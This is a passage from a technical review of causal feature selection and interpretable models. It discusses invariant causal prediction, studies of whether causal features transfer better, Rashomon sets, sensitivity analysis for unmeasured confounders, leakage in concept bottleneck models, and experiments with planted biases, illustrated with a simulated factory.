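| Workers and temperature | Weights 0.2 and 0.8, error 0.2 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2, error 0.8: fails | Weights 0.8 and 0.2, error 0.8: fails |

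If only v changes, ICP accepts the empty set and the set containing workers. These sets share no features, so ICP returns nothing. This is reasonable, because neither staffing nor energy use differs between the halls, so comparing them gives no evidence of how one affects the other. When the variance of x also rises from 1 to 4, energy use varies more in the draughty hall, and ICP rejects the empty set. It accepts only the set containing workers and returns workers, with the correct weight of 1.

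Now suppose both halls are insulated and only the variance of x differs. The model with workers and temperature then has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and an error of 0.2 in both halls, so it passes the test. It transfers perfectly, and its error is a fifth of the error with workers alone, but its weights are still wrong as estimates of causal effects. ICP gets the right answer here only because its last step takes the intersection of the feature sets that pass. The set with workers alone also passes, so the intersection excludes temperature.

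ICP usually returns nothing when there are hidden confounders. In the original factory example, batch size affects both staffing and energy use. If nobody recorded batch size, and its variance is 1 in one factory and 4 in another, the weight on workers is 2 in the first and 2.6 in the second. Because the weight differs, ICP rejects the set containing only workers. It also rejects the empty set, so it accepts no set. This is better than reporting a false cause, but the manager learns nothing about workers, even though they do affect energy use.

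An empty result is therefore hard to interpret. The outcome may have no recorded causes, the environments may be too similar, a confounder may be missing, or the sample may be too small. In a small sample, the tests fail to reject many unstable sets, so ICP accepts more sets, and these are likely to have fewer features in common. The number of tests doubles with each additional feature, so 20 features require more than a million.

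The halls are a convenient example because we know the equations. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a comment published with the paper, points out that analysts can rarely validate causal discovery with the data at hand, so they are unsure whether to trust its output.

### Readable rules built on invariance

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a model that people can read. An ordinary Set Covering Machine learns a list of conditions that must all be true before it predicts "yes", such as "more than 20 workers and an old machine". At each step, it scores every candidate condition by how many "no" cases the condition correctly rules out, minus a penalty for each "yes" case it wrongly rules out. It then adds the best condition and repeats on the remaining cases, with no protection against spurious correlations.

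The invariant version adds two tests. The algorithm may add a condition only if the outcome is equally common in every environment among the cases that condition would rule out. It stops adding conditions once the outcome is equally common in every environment among the cases that satisfy all the conditions. Afterwards, it can remove any feature not needed to keep the outcome independent of the environment. The running time grows in proportion to the number of features instead of doubling with each one.

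Godon and colleagues prove that, with perfect tests, this procedure finds all of the outcome's direct causes and none of its effects. The proof assumes that the outcome is a noisy combination of conditions that must all hold, that the environment does not affect the outcome directly, and that the environment does influence the outcome's effects. If the environment did not influence an effect, that effect could pass the tests, as temperature did when both halls were insulated.

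In their simulation, the outcome is "yes" when two causes are both present, except that it flips at random in 5% of cases. A third feature is an effect that nearly always copies the outcome, which makes it a better predictor than the two causes. The data also include one to seven irrelevant features, with 10,000 cases in each of two environments. Over 100 runs, ordinary Set Covering Machines and decision trees never relied on the causes alone, while the invariant version relied only on them in at least 96% of runs. A non-linear form of ICP did equally well with up to five irrelevant features, but succeeded in 9% of runs with six and in none with seven. Godon and colleagues attribute this drop to tests that lose statistical power as the number of features grows. With 10 to 200 irrelevant features, their own method still succeeded in 86% to 96% of runs.

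They then tested both versions on six real datasets, where the assumptions probably don't hold. They judged the selections against lists of likely causes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). With up to ten conditions, the invariant version used more of the listed causes than the ordinary version on four datasets, and about the same number on another. It beat random selection on four datasets, while the ordinary version did so on two.

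Selecting features this way made some predictions less accurate. The share of wrong predictions rose from 27% to 32% for income and from 38% to 46% for hospital readmission, where tossing a coin would give 50%, but stayed at 19% for food stamps. These error rates don't show whether the models would work in new environments, because Godon and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test cases came from the same mix of environments as the training cases. The lists of causes are expert judgements, and nobody intervened on any feature to check them. The simulation supports the claim that the method can find causes when its assumptions hold, and the real data add modest support.

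### Rewarding stability instead of testing for it

Several methods from 2026 weigh stability against accuracy. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each set of features by its average error across environments plus λ times the variance of that error, where λ sets the importance of stability. The method samples many sets with good scores and keeps the features that appear most often. It uses ICP to suggest where to search, but the scores can override these suggestions.

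On 12 public datasets, their selections gave the best predictions of the eight methods they compared. Some gains over plain ICP were small, such as 0.725 against 0.712 on German credit data (a perfect score is 1), and others were large, such as 0.984 against 0.835 for recognising physical activities. But the researchers created the environments themselves, by splitting the data on chosen attributes or altering chosen features, and they did not check whether the selected features were causes.

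Their score would often keep an effect of the outcome. Because it allows a separate model in each environment, workers and temperature together give errors of 0.2 and 0.8 in the two halls, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09. Workers alone give an error of 1 in both halls, with no variance. The score therefore keeps temperature unless λ exceeds about 5.6. It also compares only the sizes of the errors, so it could favour a feature whose weight changed between environments, provided the predictions stayed equally good.

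In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) examine an already trained model. They replace a feature's values in one environment with values drawn from a reference environment, and measure how much the predictions change. They repeat this for at least two other environments. They classify the feature as causal if the predictions always change by the same amount, and as spurious otherwise. In data on bicycle rentals, this method recovered six of eight features they regard as causal.

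The method assumes that only spurious features change distribution between environments. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that it will misclassify causes whose distributions also change. The change in the variance of x that let ICP identify workers as a cause would make workers look spurious under this method. For a linear model, the feature's weight cancels out of the score, which then depends only on how the feature is distributed in each environment and not on the outcome. An irrelevant feature with a stable distribution would therefore count as causal unless its weight was exactly zero. The score is better suited to detecting equipment offsets between hospitals than to finding causes.

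*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a related program that constructs new features, such as ratios and logarithms, and uses an estimated causal graph to steer their construction towards likely causes. It reports that accuracy fell up to four times less under changed conditions than with a similar program without causal guidance. This is also evidence about transfer, and it depends on the changes leaving the causal mechanism intact.

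### Whether causal features transfer better

Nastl and Hardt tested the belief behind these methods on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several environments, such as regions or hospitals. They trained models in some environments and tested them both there and in an environment left out of training.

They sorted the features by hand after consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as "causal" if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The wider "arguably causal" group added features that plausibly affect the outcome, and features that might both affect the outcome and be affected by it. A feature was "anti-causal" if the outcome almost certainly affects it and not the other way round.

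In the diabetes prediction task, for example, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, heart disease and strokes were anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely. The environments were racial groups.

Models using all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, in both the familiar and the unseen environments. Models using the arguably causal features came next, followed by those using only the strictly causal ones. In 7 of the 16 tasks, accuracy also fell less from the familiar to the unseen environment with all features than with causal features. The one apparent exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model's accuracy changed less only because it predicted the more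 common outcome for nearly everyone. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the unseen environment.

Nastl and Hardt also tried five training methods designed to exploit causal invariance on the eight tasks with enough environments, and none improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features. ICP returned features in only one of six tasks. Another causal discovery algorithm, PC, returned features in 4 of 14. One of its supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year.

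The strictly causal feature sets are very small, so the comparison with them is somewhat lopsided. The set for hospital mortality contains 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks, models using strictly causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. These sets undoubtedly lack many real causes. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test of the theory. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the fall in accuracy with these sets was indistinguishable from the fall with all features.

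Mistakes in sorting the features probably don't explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time, and tried 500 random sets for each task. Almost none of these sets did significantly better than the full set of features. The exceptions came from a task about predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where models transferred better without the feature recording which skill the question tested. That feature is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exceptions don't support causal selection.

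### Why all features did better

People often conclude more from the theory than it supports. A model built on direct causes is the safest choice if the features may change by any amount, but it may not be the best if they change only a little. The model from the insulated hall, which uses workers and temperature, has an error of 0.64v + 0.04 in another hall. This is lower than the error of 1 for the model that uses workers alone until v reaches 1.5, six times its value in the training data. In most buildings, the manager might do better with the model that uses an effect as a predictor. Nastl and Hardt similarly suggest that if a new environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor for the old environment is also the best for the new one.

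Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the study did not test the theory, because the datasets violate its assumptions. They re-examined three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly. The relation to the outcome changed considerably between environments for many features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, while it stayed steady for many of the other features. For example, a symptom may reliably indicate an illness in every hospital in a study, but a model restricted to causes cannot use it.

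They support this with a simulation in which the outcome depends on a causal feature and on several features that they call non-causal. The model with all features predicts better if the relation between the non-causal features and the outcome stays the same in the test data, but the model with only the causal feature predicts better if the sign of that relation reverses. The arithmetic is sound, but they assume the reversal, and the simulation doesn't show how often one happens. Their equation also generates the outcome from the "non-causal" features, so intervening on those features would change the outcome.

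Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check each feature's stability before calling it causal. Such a check would have made the study a test of stable features rather than causal ones, because a cause can have different effects in different places. For example, Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California.

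The shifting relations may instead come from unrecorded confounders. Machlanski and colleagues mention this possibility, and *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) makes it the main explanation. If a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs between environments, even a true cause can have an unstable relation to the outcome. Extra features then help because they act as proxies for the hidden variable.

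In the original factory example, suppose batch size is unrecorded, and a model trained where its variance is 1 is used in a factory where the variance is 4. With workers as the only feature, the squared error rises from 3 to 6. Adding the order-form estimate of batch size as a second feature lowers the error in both settings, and it rises only from 2.33 to 3.67. The estimate therefore makes the model more accurate and more portable, even though it has no causal effect in the factory.

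Reddy and colleagues' evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker than the argument. They show that in eight of the benchmark tasks, the features, the outcome and the relation between them all differ across environments. Hidden confounding would produce these differences, but so would a change in the mechanism itself, such as different eligibility rules for food stamps in each state. They asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest specific confounders. They also report that, for seven tasks, the environment supplies about 1.9 to 2.1 units of information about the outcome beyond what the features supply. These figures can't be correct as stated, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information.

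Their comparison of feature sets is more useful. It gives the average accuracy in unseen environments for five training methods, without careful tuning.

| Training method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst environment's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
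| IRM (seeks one classifier that is best in every environment) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx (penalises differences in error between environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal features do worst with every method, as in the original study. But the arguably causal features do slightly better than the full set with three of the five methods, and XGBoost, the most accurate method, loses only 0.3 percentage points by using them. So in these tasks, leaving out the features that nobody believes to be causes does little harm to accuracy but doesn't reliably improve it.

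The replies give good reasons why causal features failed to transfer better, but they don't change the practical finding. Someone who wants accurate predictions in a similar hospital or state should usually start with every feature that will be available there. The case for causal selection is stronger when the relations seem likely to change sharply, but people need to say in advance what will change and why.

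Nastl and Hardt compared predictions with outcomes in 16 tasks, but no one changed a feature to see what would happen, so none of this evidence shows what effect a feature truly has. High blood pressure can help a diabetes model transfer between populations, but that does not mean that lowering a patient's blood pressure would cure diabetes. Similarly, the poor transfer of education or race as predictors does not show that they have no effect.

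Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods do help with transfer, predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical records system and predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital. For pneumonia, the expected change is large and well understood, because asthmatic patients at home would not get intensive care. Restricting the model to plausible causes would still not be enough, because asthma is a plausible cause and would stay in the model with its misleading weight.

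## What a selected set of features leaves unexplained

Even a carefully chosen set of features leaves out information that a reader needs for a causal claim. A variable may be missing because a correlated one took its place, or because nobody recorded it. A different set of features might have predicted just as well. A feature in the model may also help it predict because of how people recorded that feature, which a reader cannot tell from the feature's name.

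### Variables that a correlated one replaced

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares two versions of the EBM. The ordinary version adds small trees to the features in turn. The sparse version, EBM-BF (for "best first"), adds each tree to whichever feature reduces the error most. If two features carry much of the same information, the stronger one keeps getting the next tree and the weaker one ends up with a nearly flat curve. By the omitted-variable formula, the stronger feature's curve then includes part of the weaker one's effect.

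Both versions were trained on the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 defendants in Broward County, to predict reoffending from six features. The ordinary EBM gave race a clear effect on the predicted risk, while the sparse version gave it almost none. The two models scored 74.3 and 74.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so accuracy can't settle which estimate of race's effect to believe. A reader who saw only the sparse model might conclude that the data contain no racial disparity once the other features are known.

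The researchers also retrained the ordinary EBM without race and without sex. The table shows how much each change raised the cross-entropy loss, which for one person is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The Adult data come from the 1994 American census, and the models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset and group | People | Sparse version | Without race | Without sex |
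|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | +0.49% | +0.10% | +0.23% |
| COMPAS, white | 2,103 | −0.02% | −0.01% | −0.23% |
| COMPAS, Black | 3,175 | +0.72% | +0.06% | +0.57% |
| COMPAS, women | 1,175 | +0.82% | −0.30% | +0.99% |
| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | +6.48% | +6.08% | −1.14% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | −2.26% | +1.39% | −5.32% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | +5.27% | +0.15% | +2.34% |
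| Adult, men | 21,790 | +4.78% | +0.12% | +1.54% |
| Adult, women | 10,771 | +7.39% | +0.26% | +5.78% |
| Adult, American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | +7.13% | +5.61% | −1.62% |
| Adult, "Other" race | 271 | +19.05% | +1.04% | +0.47% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models can be unfair to small groups, but the COMPAS figures are weak evidence for this. The sparse model's average loss for the 31 Asian defendants is only 0.03 higher than the ordinary model's. A single defendant could account for that difference if the predicted probability of what actually happened fell from 60% to 24%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the sparse model did better than the ordinary one, and removing sex as a feature helped more than any other change. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the sparse model gives sex little weight, but with only 11 people, chance is at least as good an explanation.

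The Adult groups are larger, but the 19% increase for "Other" also needs careful interpretation. Removing race from the ordinary EBM raised this group's loss by only 1%, so the flat race curve can't explain most of the increase. The sparse model must also fit the group worse through its other features. The percentage is large partly because the group's loss was low to begin with. It rose from 0.137 to 0.164, an increase of 0.027, compared with 0.014 for everyone. Women have a larger percentage increase than men but a smaller absolute one (0.011 against 0.015), so whom the sparse model harms more depends on which measure is used.

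Rare groups are a more general concern because training minimises average error, and a group that makes up 0.5% of the population hardly affects the average. If belonging to that group raises the outcome by one unit, leaving out the membership column adds about 0.005 to the mean squared error overall but about 1 within the group. CORELS penalises each rule by the equivalent of one percentage point of error, so it would never add a rule for such a group, even one that corrected every mistake about its members.

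The dense model's race curve may still be wrong, because fitting features in turn can spread credit across correlated features, including one that has no effect of its own. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which GAM is more "causally" correct, and they recommend dense models for drawing attention to possible bias.

Their simulations also complicate the case against sparsity. They generated new outcomes from known curves, measured how closely each method recovered those curves, and scored each method by its worst result across five ways of generating the data. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary EBM averaged 38 and the sparse version 23. But FLAM, which penalises changes within a curve and also concentrates on few features, did best, at 54. Recovery seems to depend on how a method achieves sparsity as well as on how sparse its models are.

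### Other features that would have predicted as well

FLAM and a GAM with smooth curves both showed a race effect in the COMPAS data. In FLAM, a defendant's length of stay in jail had no effect on risk, but in the smooth GAM, risk rose strongly with length of stay. Across the study's ten datasets, the average accuracy scores of the four best GAM methods were within 0.2 points of one another.

Different models can predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. To define it, an analyst chooses a class of models, such as linear models or small decision trees, and a limit on the error.

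In the factory from the discussion of confidence intervals, the number of workers x closely follows batch size z, and energy use is x + 0.3z plus noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, changing the best weights on x and z by a and b adds 1.25a² + 2ab + b² to the squared error. Suppose we accept every linear model whose error is at most 5% above the minimum.

| Model | Weight on workers | Weight on batch size | Squared error |
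|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Workers alone | 1.24 | 0 | 1.018 |
| Batch size alone | 0 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Range over the Rashomon set | 0.55 to 1.45 | −0.20 to 0.80 | up to 1.05 |

Every model in the set uses the number of workers, because a model with batch size alone is 25% worse than the best model. Some models omit batch size, and an analyst who wants a short model would choose the one with workers alone. That model loses little accuracy, but it leaves out batch size, the confounder, so its weight on workers is too high.

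Analysts can report a feature's importance across the whole set of near-optimal models, as a range like the ones in the table. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does this for linear and logistic models with few features, and also reports how often the near-optimal models select each feature. This frequency can mislead when columns are near-copies. If four columns are interchangeable and every model uses exactly one of them, each may appear in only a quarter of the models, even though every good model needs the information they share.

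*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how misleading a single model can be. It ranks features by how much worse the trees become without each one, first using only the best tree and then using at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was −0.22 on the "bank" dataset, 0.02 on "anneal" and 0.71 on "diabetes". Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlations to 0.64, 0.59 and 0.89, so a moderately large collection of models can remove much of the problem.

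The lasso selected different features from one sample of houses to the next, and a Rashomon set shows the same kind of choice within a single sample. However, the set contains only models built from recorded columns. Suppose nobody recorded batch size in the original factory, where energy use is x + 2z plus noise. The models within 5% of the best then put a weight between 1.73 and 2.27 on workers, although the true effect is 1.

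### Variables that nobody measured

An analyst can't recover an unrecorded batch size from the other columns, but can calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the omitted-variable formula for this purpose:

|bias| = (s_Y / s_D) × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

Here D is the treatment and Y is the outcome. R²_D is the share of the treatment's remaining variance, after regression on the recorded features, that the missing variable explains. R²_Y is the same share for the outcome, with the treatment also in the regression. s_Y and s_D are the standard deviations of the parts of the outcome and the treatment that the recorded data leave unexplained.

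The formula gives the correct bias in the original factory. Batch size explains half the variance in the number of workers, and two-thirds of the variance in energy use that the number of workers leaves unexplained. The unexplained variances are 3 for energy use and 2 for workers. The bias is therefore √(3/2) × √((2/3 × 1/2) / (1/2)) = 1, which equals the difference between the fitted weight of 2 and the true effect of 1.

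Cinelli and Hazlett apply the formula to a study of refugees from Darfur, where the Sudanese government and an allied militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. They ask whether being injured in an attack made people more or less willing to make peace. The data cover 1,276 people who were in their villages during an attack, and the regression adjusts for village, gender, age, occupation and a few other features. Within a village, the attackers had almost no information about whom they would hit, so injury was arguably a matter of chance, although the militia targeted women for sexual violence. But people in the centre of a village may have suffered more injuries and also held different views about peace.

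The worked example in *sensitivity analysis* reports that injured people scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, with a standard error of 0.023. The ratio s_Y / s_D equals the standard error times the square root of the degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of estimated weights). These come to about 783, because the model has a separate weight for each village, so the ratio is 0.65. A confounder that explained 10% of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes could cause a bias of

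0.65 × √(0.1 × 0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.069

This would reduce the estimate from 0.097 to about 0.029, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett describe software, *sensemakr*, that performs these calculations. It reports a robustness value, the share of variance that a confounder would have to explain in both the treatment and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. Readers can compute it from a published regression table. If f is the estimate divided by its standard error and by the square root of the degrees of freedom, the robustness value is ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²). For Darfur, f is 0.15 and the robustness value is 13.9%. A confounder that explained less than 13.9% of both the treatment and the outcome could not account for the whole estimate, though one that explained 7.6% of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. In the worst case,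 where the confounder explains all the remaining variance in the outcome, it would need to explain only 2.2% of the variance in injury to reduce the estimate to zero.

Judging whether a confounder that strong is plausible requires knowledge of Darfur. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the confounder with a recorded feature. For example, one might argue from the attackers' behavior that nothing unrecorded predicts injury within a village as well as gender does. Cinelli and Hazlett's method uses that assumption to calculate a limit on the bias. They warn against the common practice of assuming that the confounder is as strong as gender appears to be in the data, because omitting the confounder distorts the observed figures for gender too.

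The formula is exact for one missing variable in a linear regression and gives an upper limit for several that act together. It assumes that the regression would be correct if it included the missing variable. If the recorded features include a collider or an effect of the outcome, that regression is also wrong, even when the robustness value is high. The formula also applies to only one treatment at a time.

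*An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that different ways of measuring a confounder's strength also lead to different checks. The data can't refute even the assumption of zero bias. Still, these calculations make people state how much confounding they are assuming, which researchers seldom do. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 that made a clear causal argument without a randomised experiment. Only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

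Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, ask whether a feature would still matter to predictions if the missing variables were available. Their method starts with the best prediction rule for each group of people who share the same value of the missing variable. It enlarges the Rashomon set until it contains all these rules, then widens the range of importance values further to allow for sampling error and differences between the groups.

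They apply it to credit records in which one feature, the External Risk Estimate, is a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. Every near-optimal model built from the recorded features relies on this score. The best tree is 71% accurate, but if the rules for the missing variable could be as little as 68% accurate, the enlarged set includes models that ignore the score. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features, such as income, could easily replace it. This goes further than their result, which only means that the data can't rule out a replacement, and nobody has shown that income would be one.

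In their tests on partly simulated data, the ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. But the researchers gave the method the true strength of the missing variables, which a bank would have to guess. The ranges also describe importance for prediction, not the effect of changing someone's score.

### How a feature came to carry its information

A feature's name usually describes what someone meant to measure, but its values can also reflect how the measuring was done. Chang and colleagues found an example in the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients, where one feature measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM's curve for predicted risk of death drops sharply at a value of 332. Doctors usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. So a value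 of 332 mostly means that a doctor saw no need for the test.

The same model's curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. The researchers suggest that doctors begin more aggressive treatment at these thresholds, which would make this another case like asthma in the pneumonia data. But when they simulated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. A dip is therefore a reason to ask the doctors, but it can't by itself establish that the treatment caused it.

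The problem is greater when a model creates its own features. A concept bottleneck model turns an image into scores for concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the grade of a tumour, and then predicts the outcome from those scores. The final step is often a linear model, which a person can read like any other feature-based model, but its features are themselves predictions. If training adjusts both steps together, the scores can include information unrelated to the named concepts. Researchers call this leakage, which differs from the leakage of future information in the hall-temperature example.

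*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this. Suppose it scores high-grade tumours at 0.95 if the cancer has spread and 0.80 if it hasn't, and low-grade tumours at 0.20 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 then classifies every tumour's grade correctly, but the last step of the model can use the small differences within each grade to tell which cancers have spread. A doctor who sees a large weight on "tumour grade" would be wrong about why the model recommends a treatment, and correcting the grade by hand would also disturb the hidden information about spread.

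Parisini and colleagues measure this with a leakage score for each concept:

leakage = I(score; outcome) / H(outcome) − I(true concept; outcome) / H(outcome)

I is mutual information, H(outcome) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and negative results count as zero. In the cancer example, suppose half the cancers of each grade have spread, and the treatment depends only on whether the cancer has spread. The true grade then gives no information about the treatment, while the score determines it completely, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

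To show that measuring accuracy is not enough to detect leakage, the researchers compared pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy. In one pair, trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, both models identified every concept and outcome correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, which should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. One model stayed at full accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. In a pair trained on a simple table of numbers, the difference was 30 percentage points. Across eight groups of experiments, the correlation between a model's leakage score and its loss of accuracy after such corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is a useful but imperfect warning.

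When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they trained. In an ordinary table, a missing variable can affect the other features' weights only through correlations that already exist in the data. In a concept bottleneck model, training can change the features themselves to carry the missing information, so the named concepts become less trustworthy as the list gets shorter.

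A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores for four designs, based on one training run of each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts carry no hidden information and it scored close to zero. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a wider definition of leakage that includes information that bypasses the concepts in this way.

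The simplest remedy is to train the two steps separately and round every score to yes or no before the last step. This removes the small differences that carried the hidden information, along with the accuracy that depended on them. With many concepts missing, a model given the true values of the rest identified 84% of birds correctly, compared with 100% with the full list. Rounding also can't show what the model used to predict that a concept was present. If the model correctly inferred a tumour grade from a mark left by one hospital's scanner, there would be no leakage by this measure, because the predicted grade matches the true one.

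### What a short model lets a reader check

Defenders of sparse models can reply that people can at least check a short model, but will never read all of a long one. Rudin and colleagues argue, more carefully, that an interpretable model does not necessarily create trust, and may create distrust, but lets people decide for themselves whether to trust it.

Using only a few features makes a model's predictions easier to check and challenge. With the CORELS rule list for Broward County, a defence lawyer can look up the client's age, sex and number of prior offences and work out the prediction in a minute. If the court has recorded the wrong age, she can find the mistake and show whether it changes the prediction. She can also confirm that race is not an input, and argue that it is unfair to predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20 but not for women of the same age. Most of this is impractical with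 a model that has 130 inputs.

But she can't tell from the rules whether the number of prior offences stands in for race or for how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood. She also can't tell which other rule lists would have been as accurate, or whether one of them would have given her client a different prediction. The rules don't show how often they are wrong about people in small groups, either. Answering any of these questions requires the data, and answering some requires variables that the court never recorded.

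An accurate short model may be a reason to look for alternatives. Rudin and colleagues cite work showing that when many different models are nearly equally accurate, it is more likely that at least one is simple. This supports their case for searching for simple models, but it also means that a simple model often has many alternatives that are about as accurate and use different features.

A dense model can have too many curves to check, but a person could look at every curve for the datasets that Chang and colleagues used, which have between 6 and 57 features. With that few features, an organisation could use the short model for decisions and fit a dense one to the same data as a check. In the COMPAS data, the disagreement between the two race curves is easy to see side by side, and someone can then investigate what the other features were standing in for.

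## Experiments with deliberately biased datasets

With real data, it is hard to tell which of two equally accurate models has the right curve for race, because nobody knows the true effect. Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves or by altering real data in a known way. They often plant a bias, a spurious correlation of known form and strength, and measure how much each model relies on it.

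### Planting a bias and measuring reliance

A full experiment has five steps:

1. Write the equations that generate the outcome, which fixes every true effect.
2. Add a feature that does not cause the outcome, and set the strength of its correlation with the outcome.
3. Decide which features to offer and which selection method to run, and vary one of these at a time.
4. Train a model on each version of the data.
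5. Test the models on fresh data of the same kind, on data in which the planted correlation no longer holds, and on data from simulated interventions.

Suppose energy use is y = x + e, where x is the number of workers, e is noise, and both have variance 1. The experimenter gives each batch an inspection code equal to the batch's energy use plus random noise of variance v. The code affects nothing, but a linear model with both features gives it a weight of 1/(1 + v), by the same algebra as for the hall temperature.

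The experimenter can then break the correlation in three ways. Blanking replaces every code with the average, shuffling assigns the codes to batches at random, and reversing gives high codes to batches with low energy use. The table shows the same fitted model's squared error in each case, assuming unlimited data.

| Noise in the code (v) | Correlation with energy use | Weight on the code | Error, correlation intact | Error, codes blanked | Error, codes shuffled | Error, correlation reversed |
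|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 3.08 | 5.96 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.76 |

A model with workers alone has an error of 1 throughout, and always guessing the average gives 2.

The weight on the code is the simplest measure of reliance, but it depends on the units and is available only if people can read the model. Loss of accuracy works for any model, but as the top row shows, its size depends heavily on how the experimenter breaks the correlation. The loss can also include the effects of anything else that changed in the test data.

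Another measure is how much the prediction changes when only the planted feature changes. For a linear model, this is the weight times the size of the change, so at v = 0.25, raising the code by one standard deviation (1.5 units) raises the prediction by 1.2. For a GAM, it is the difference between two heights on the shape curve, and for a black box, the experimenter runs the model twice and compares the predictions. This measure can be computed without outcomes, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model might lose by relying on the feature.

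All three can understate the problem if the bias appears in more than one column. Suppose the factory prints the code twice and the training method splits the weight equally, 0.4 on each copy. Altering one copy changes the prediction half as much as before. Shuffling one copy raises the error from 0.2 to only 0.92, which looks better than the model with workers alone. Shuffling both together raises it to 3.08.

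The choice of available features also matters. At v = 0.25, a model with only the code has an error of 0.22, which rises to 3.78 after shuffling. As in the two halls, a selector limited to one feature picks the planted one at v = 0.25 and workers at v = 4.

To test an intervention, the experimenter adds one worker to every batch and runs the equations again. Energy use and the code both rise by 1 on average. If the model for v = 0.25 gets the new number of workers but the old codes, its prediction rises by only 0.2. If it also gets the new codes, its prediction rises by the correct amount, 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The same model can therefore fail or pass depending on whether the experimenter updates its other inputs. If someone only writes a higher code on each batch, the prediction rises but energy use stays the same.

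### The simulated factory in full

Zapata Gonzalez applies much of this design to interpretable models, using a simulated factory where workers and energy use are linked only through batch size. He generated 8,000 production batches for training and another 8,000 for testing, from equations with linear, sinusoidal, logarithmic and interaction terms.

He trained six kinds of model in two versions. The all-feature version predicted energy use from everything else in the data. The graph-based version predicted it only from its direct causes, batch size and productivity, and used further models to predict productivity and the number of workers from their causes. He tested both versions under do(size = 300). The table shows total error as a percentage of total energy use.

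| Model | Test data, all features | Test data, graph-based | do(size = 300), all features | do(size = 300), graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.22 | 0.15 | 10.2 | 0.41 |
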